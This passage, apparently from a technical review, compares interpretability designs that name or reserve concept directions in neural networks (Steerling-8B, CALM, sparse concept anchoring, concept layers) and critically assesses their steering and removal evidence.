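For a fairer comparison, the Guide Labs researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed shift in how performance scales, not a penalty that grows with size. The error of the models with the module fell slightly faster with more computing power, which supports their conclusion over the range they tested. The faster fall is partly because the module takes up a smaller share of larger models, from about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model to 4% of Steerling-8B. It may therefore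 stop once the module is a small part of the model.

### Do the representations become more disentangled with scale?

The Guide Labs researchers report that these designs achieve disentanglement inside large language models, but they use the word in a narrower sense than the literature on factors of variation. They measure the covariance between the named part k̂ and the unnamed part û. A low value means the two parts have little linear relationship. Like whitening, this measure misses nonlinear dependence, and it doesn't test whether named concepts such as "sports" and "politics" are separate.

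The measure also depends on the size of the vectors. Halving every value of û would reduce the measure by three quarters, even though û would contain the same information.

Among the smaller models, those trained with more computing power had lower (better) scores. This trend predicted a score of 2.19 for Steerling-8B, and the final model reached 1.55. But the score worsened sharply in the last third of the main training run, peaking at about 2.7. It recovered after the researchers changed the penalty and trained the model further on different data, so scale alone didn't produce the final result.

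There is better evidence that concept vectors match their names more closely in larger models. A language model rated how well each concept's name fit the tokens its vector favours, and the ratings rose with computing power. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5.

### Can a user steer it?

If a concept vector drives the output, adding it to the activations should make the text express that concept. The Guide Labs researchers tested this on 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2.

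| Version of Steerling-8B | Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| After main training | Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| After main training | Adding the concept vector | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| After further training | Adding the concept vector | 1.247 | 1.064 |

The vectors clearly affect the text, but a simple prompt gave much better writing. In the first version, roughly a third of the vectors never activated their concept at any strength, a problem that affected less frequent concepts. The further training included short phases that taught the model to respond to added vectors, so the last row partly measures the effect of that training. The test also adds the vector in earlier layers, before the model splits h into concepts. It shows that the vector can change the output, but it doesn't show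 that the concept caused an ordinary answer.

### Whitening the last layer

Concept whitening needs a training phase in which the network adapts to its new axes. In *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content*, Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025) present CALM, a method that applies the same steps to trained language models without retraining them and aims to suppress harmful answers.

They start with final-layer activations for three kinds of text: harmful answers to harmful requests, harmless answers to the same requests, and normal answers to everyday questions. After whitening, they remove the average direction of the normal answers, which mostly reflects general style. They then find the K strongest directions in the harmful answers and the K strongest in the harmless ones, and rotate the space so that each lines up with an axis. As the model writes, CALM changes the activations x to

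W⁻¹Q⁻¹PQW(x − μ) + μ

W is the whitening matrix, Q is the rotation, μ is the average activation, and P sets the K harmful axes to zero. The inverses return the result to the original space so that the model can use it. Unlike in the original method, the researchers interpret the axes after finding them instead of choosing the concepts beforehand.

The evaluation of CALM used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. Given pairs of prepared answers, the pretrained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters assigned lower perplexity to the harmful answer than to the harmless one 78% of the time. CALM with 20 harmful axes reduced this to 45%, compared with 58% for ProFS, an earlier method that removes directions without whitening. But CALM also doubled the perplexity of the harmless answers, from 5.25 to 10.55.

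The same setting made the result slightly worse on the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions, raising the figure from 22% to 25%. On a version with the tendency to refuse removed, ProFS did better than CALM, with a best result of 28% compared with 37%.

Belo and colleagues also counted which method scored best on each of three measures across eight models, and CALM did so in 17 of 24 cases. This count overstates how well both methods would perform in practice, because a user has to choose one setting and a method's best scores can come from different settings. For example, CALM scored best on all three measures for the instruction-trained Llama 3, but it removed 1 direction for the first measure, 20 for the second and 5 for the third.

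### Does whitening find meaningful directions?

CALM's comparison with ProFS doesn't show why whitening sometimes helps. Whitening might help by revealing meaningful directions, or just by shrinking the directions in which activations vary most. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested these explanations on a different task, with 17 language models and four language pairs.

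The researchers took the direction for a concept in one language, such as the difference between male and female words, and tried to convert it into the matching direction in another language. The simplest method finds the rotation that best lines up the two languages' spaces. Another version whitens both spaces, rotates, then undoes the whitening. As a control, they stretched and shrank the space by the same amounts but along random directions.

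The real whitening beat the simple rotation in 50.3% of the 68 combinations of model and language pair, and the random control beat the rotation in 51.0%. The results therefore gave no sign that the real directions helped, and whitening itself had hardly any advantage. Detecting this required a random control, as it did for the nonsense word groups that looked orthogonal after whitening.

The result doesn't refute CALM, which whitens with the covariance of activations and aims to suppress harmful answers. Acharya and colleagues whitened with the covariance of the vectors that score possible tokens, and they were converting concepts between languages. But running the same kind of control on CALM would show whether it needs its particular directions.

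They also found that, in most of the models, concept directions lay further towards the low-variance end of the space than random directions did. Whitening enlarges low-variance directions, so it could still make concepts easier to detect.

### Reserving an axis before training

Concept whitening and CALM look for a concept in activations that earlier layers have already computed. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead train the earlier layers to put a concept in a chosen place.

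Their network scales each list of latent values z to length 1, so every input lies on the surface of a sphere. The loss adds several terms to the network's ordinary task:

- The separation term is the average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of inputs. Two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 add 0.37, but a similarity of 0.9 adds only 0.00003, so the term pushes apart only inputs that almost coincide.
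- The anchor term is 1 − z · v, where v is the direction reserved for the concept. It applies only to examples with that concept's label.
- The subspace term is the sum of zᵢ² over all axes outside a reserved group. It suits concepts that need several axes, such as position on a colour wheel.
- Repulsion terms do the reverse and push inputs away from a reserved direction or group of axes. They apply to all inputs and need no labels.

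Fraser and Wielopolski tested this on small autoencoders that compress RGB colours into four or five latent values. They reserved the first axis for red, using about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064.

Subtracting the red component from the latent values raised the squared error for pure red from 0 to 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 that an output of middle grey would give. The errors for lime, purple and other unrelated colours stayed at zero. When the researchers instead deleted the weights connected to the red axis, the error rose by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, because nothing had stopped the network from using that axis for other colours.

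The repulsion terms fixed this by clearing the axis early in training, before the anchor term moved red onto it. Deleting the weights then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the other tested colours unchanged. This is the cleanest removal of a concept among these designs, but the figures come from a model chosen from 60 training runs for its selectivity.

The experiment is still very different from a language model. All the information about a colour must pass through four or five numbers, so removing one axis can remove red completely. A language model has thousands of latent axes in each layer, and later layers can recover a removed concept from other words in the text. Red also has an exact definition in this dataset, whereas people may disagree about which sentences are deceptive.

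### Inserting concepts into a trained model

In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) modify a trained model instead. They choose 100 Wikipedia categories and use the model's early layers to compute a vector for each category name. A new layer measures how similar the current activations are to each vector, then converts the 100 similarities back into activations. This loses anything the 100 vectors can't express, so the researchers retrain the later layers to imitate the original model.

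They tested this on a sentence encoder with six layers and 384 latent axes, which classifies text but doesn't generate it. On three datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.34 percentage points. However, the conversion depends only on the space that the 100 vectors span, so 100 random vectors might preserve accuracy too. The automatically chosen concepts were also uneven. The set for restaurant and business reviews included "Cuisine" and "Pubs", but also "Potato museums" and "Entertainment in Chennai".

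To test whether they could control a model that judges reviews, Bidusa and Markovitch reduced its "Economy" concept. The model then changed its judgment of some reviews that complained about prices from negative to positive. They present a few examples as a proof of concept but don't report a success rate.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Capability lost | Share of the computation that is named | Evidence that the named part drives the output |
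|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% on benchmarks, against an average of 57.8% for six models trained with more computing power | 87.6% of the last step for named and unnamed concepts together, with no separate figure for named ones | Adding a concept vector makes the concept appear, at some cost in quality |
| CALM | Perplexity of harmless answers up from 5.25 to 10.55 on pretrained Llama 3 with 20 harmful axes | 40 of 4,096 axes at that setting, interpreted afterwards | Removing the harmful axes lowers the preference for harmful answers on some models but not others |
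| Sparse Concept Anchoring | No visible reconstruction error before removal, in a toy model | One of five axes | Deleting the red axis removes red and leaves the other tested colours intact |
| Concept layers | At most 0.34 percentage points of accuracy, in a small encoder | Everything that passes through the inserted layer, but not the layers around it | A few changed reviews, with no success rate reported |

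The shares in the third column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs. A more comparable test would delete only the named part, hold everything else fixed and measure how much worse the model does at its ordinary task. For Steerling-8B, this would mean setting k̂ to zero without recalculating ε. If the model still predicted text almost as well, its named concepts would explain little of what it does, even if their names were accurate.
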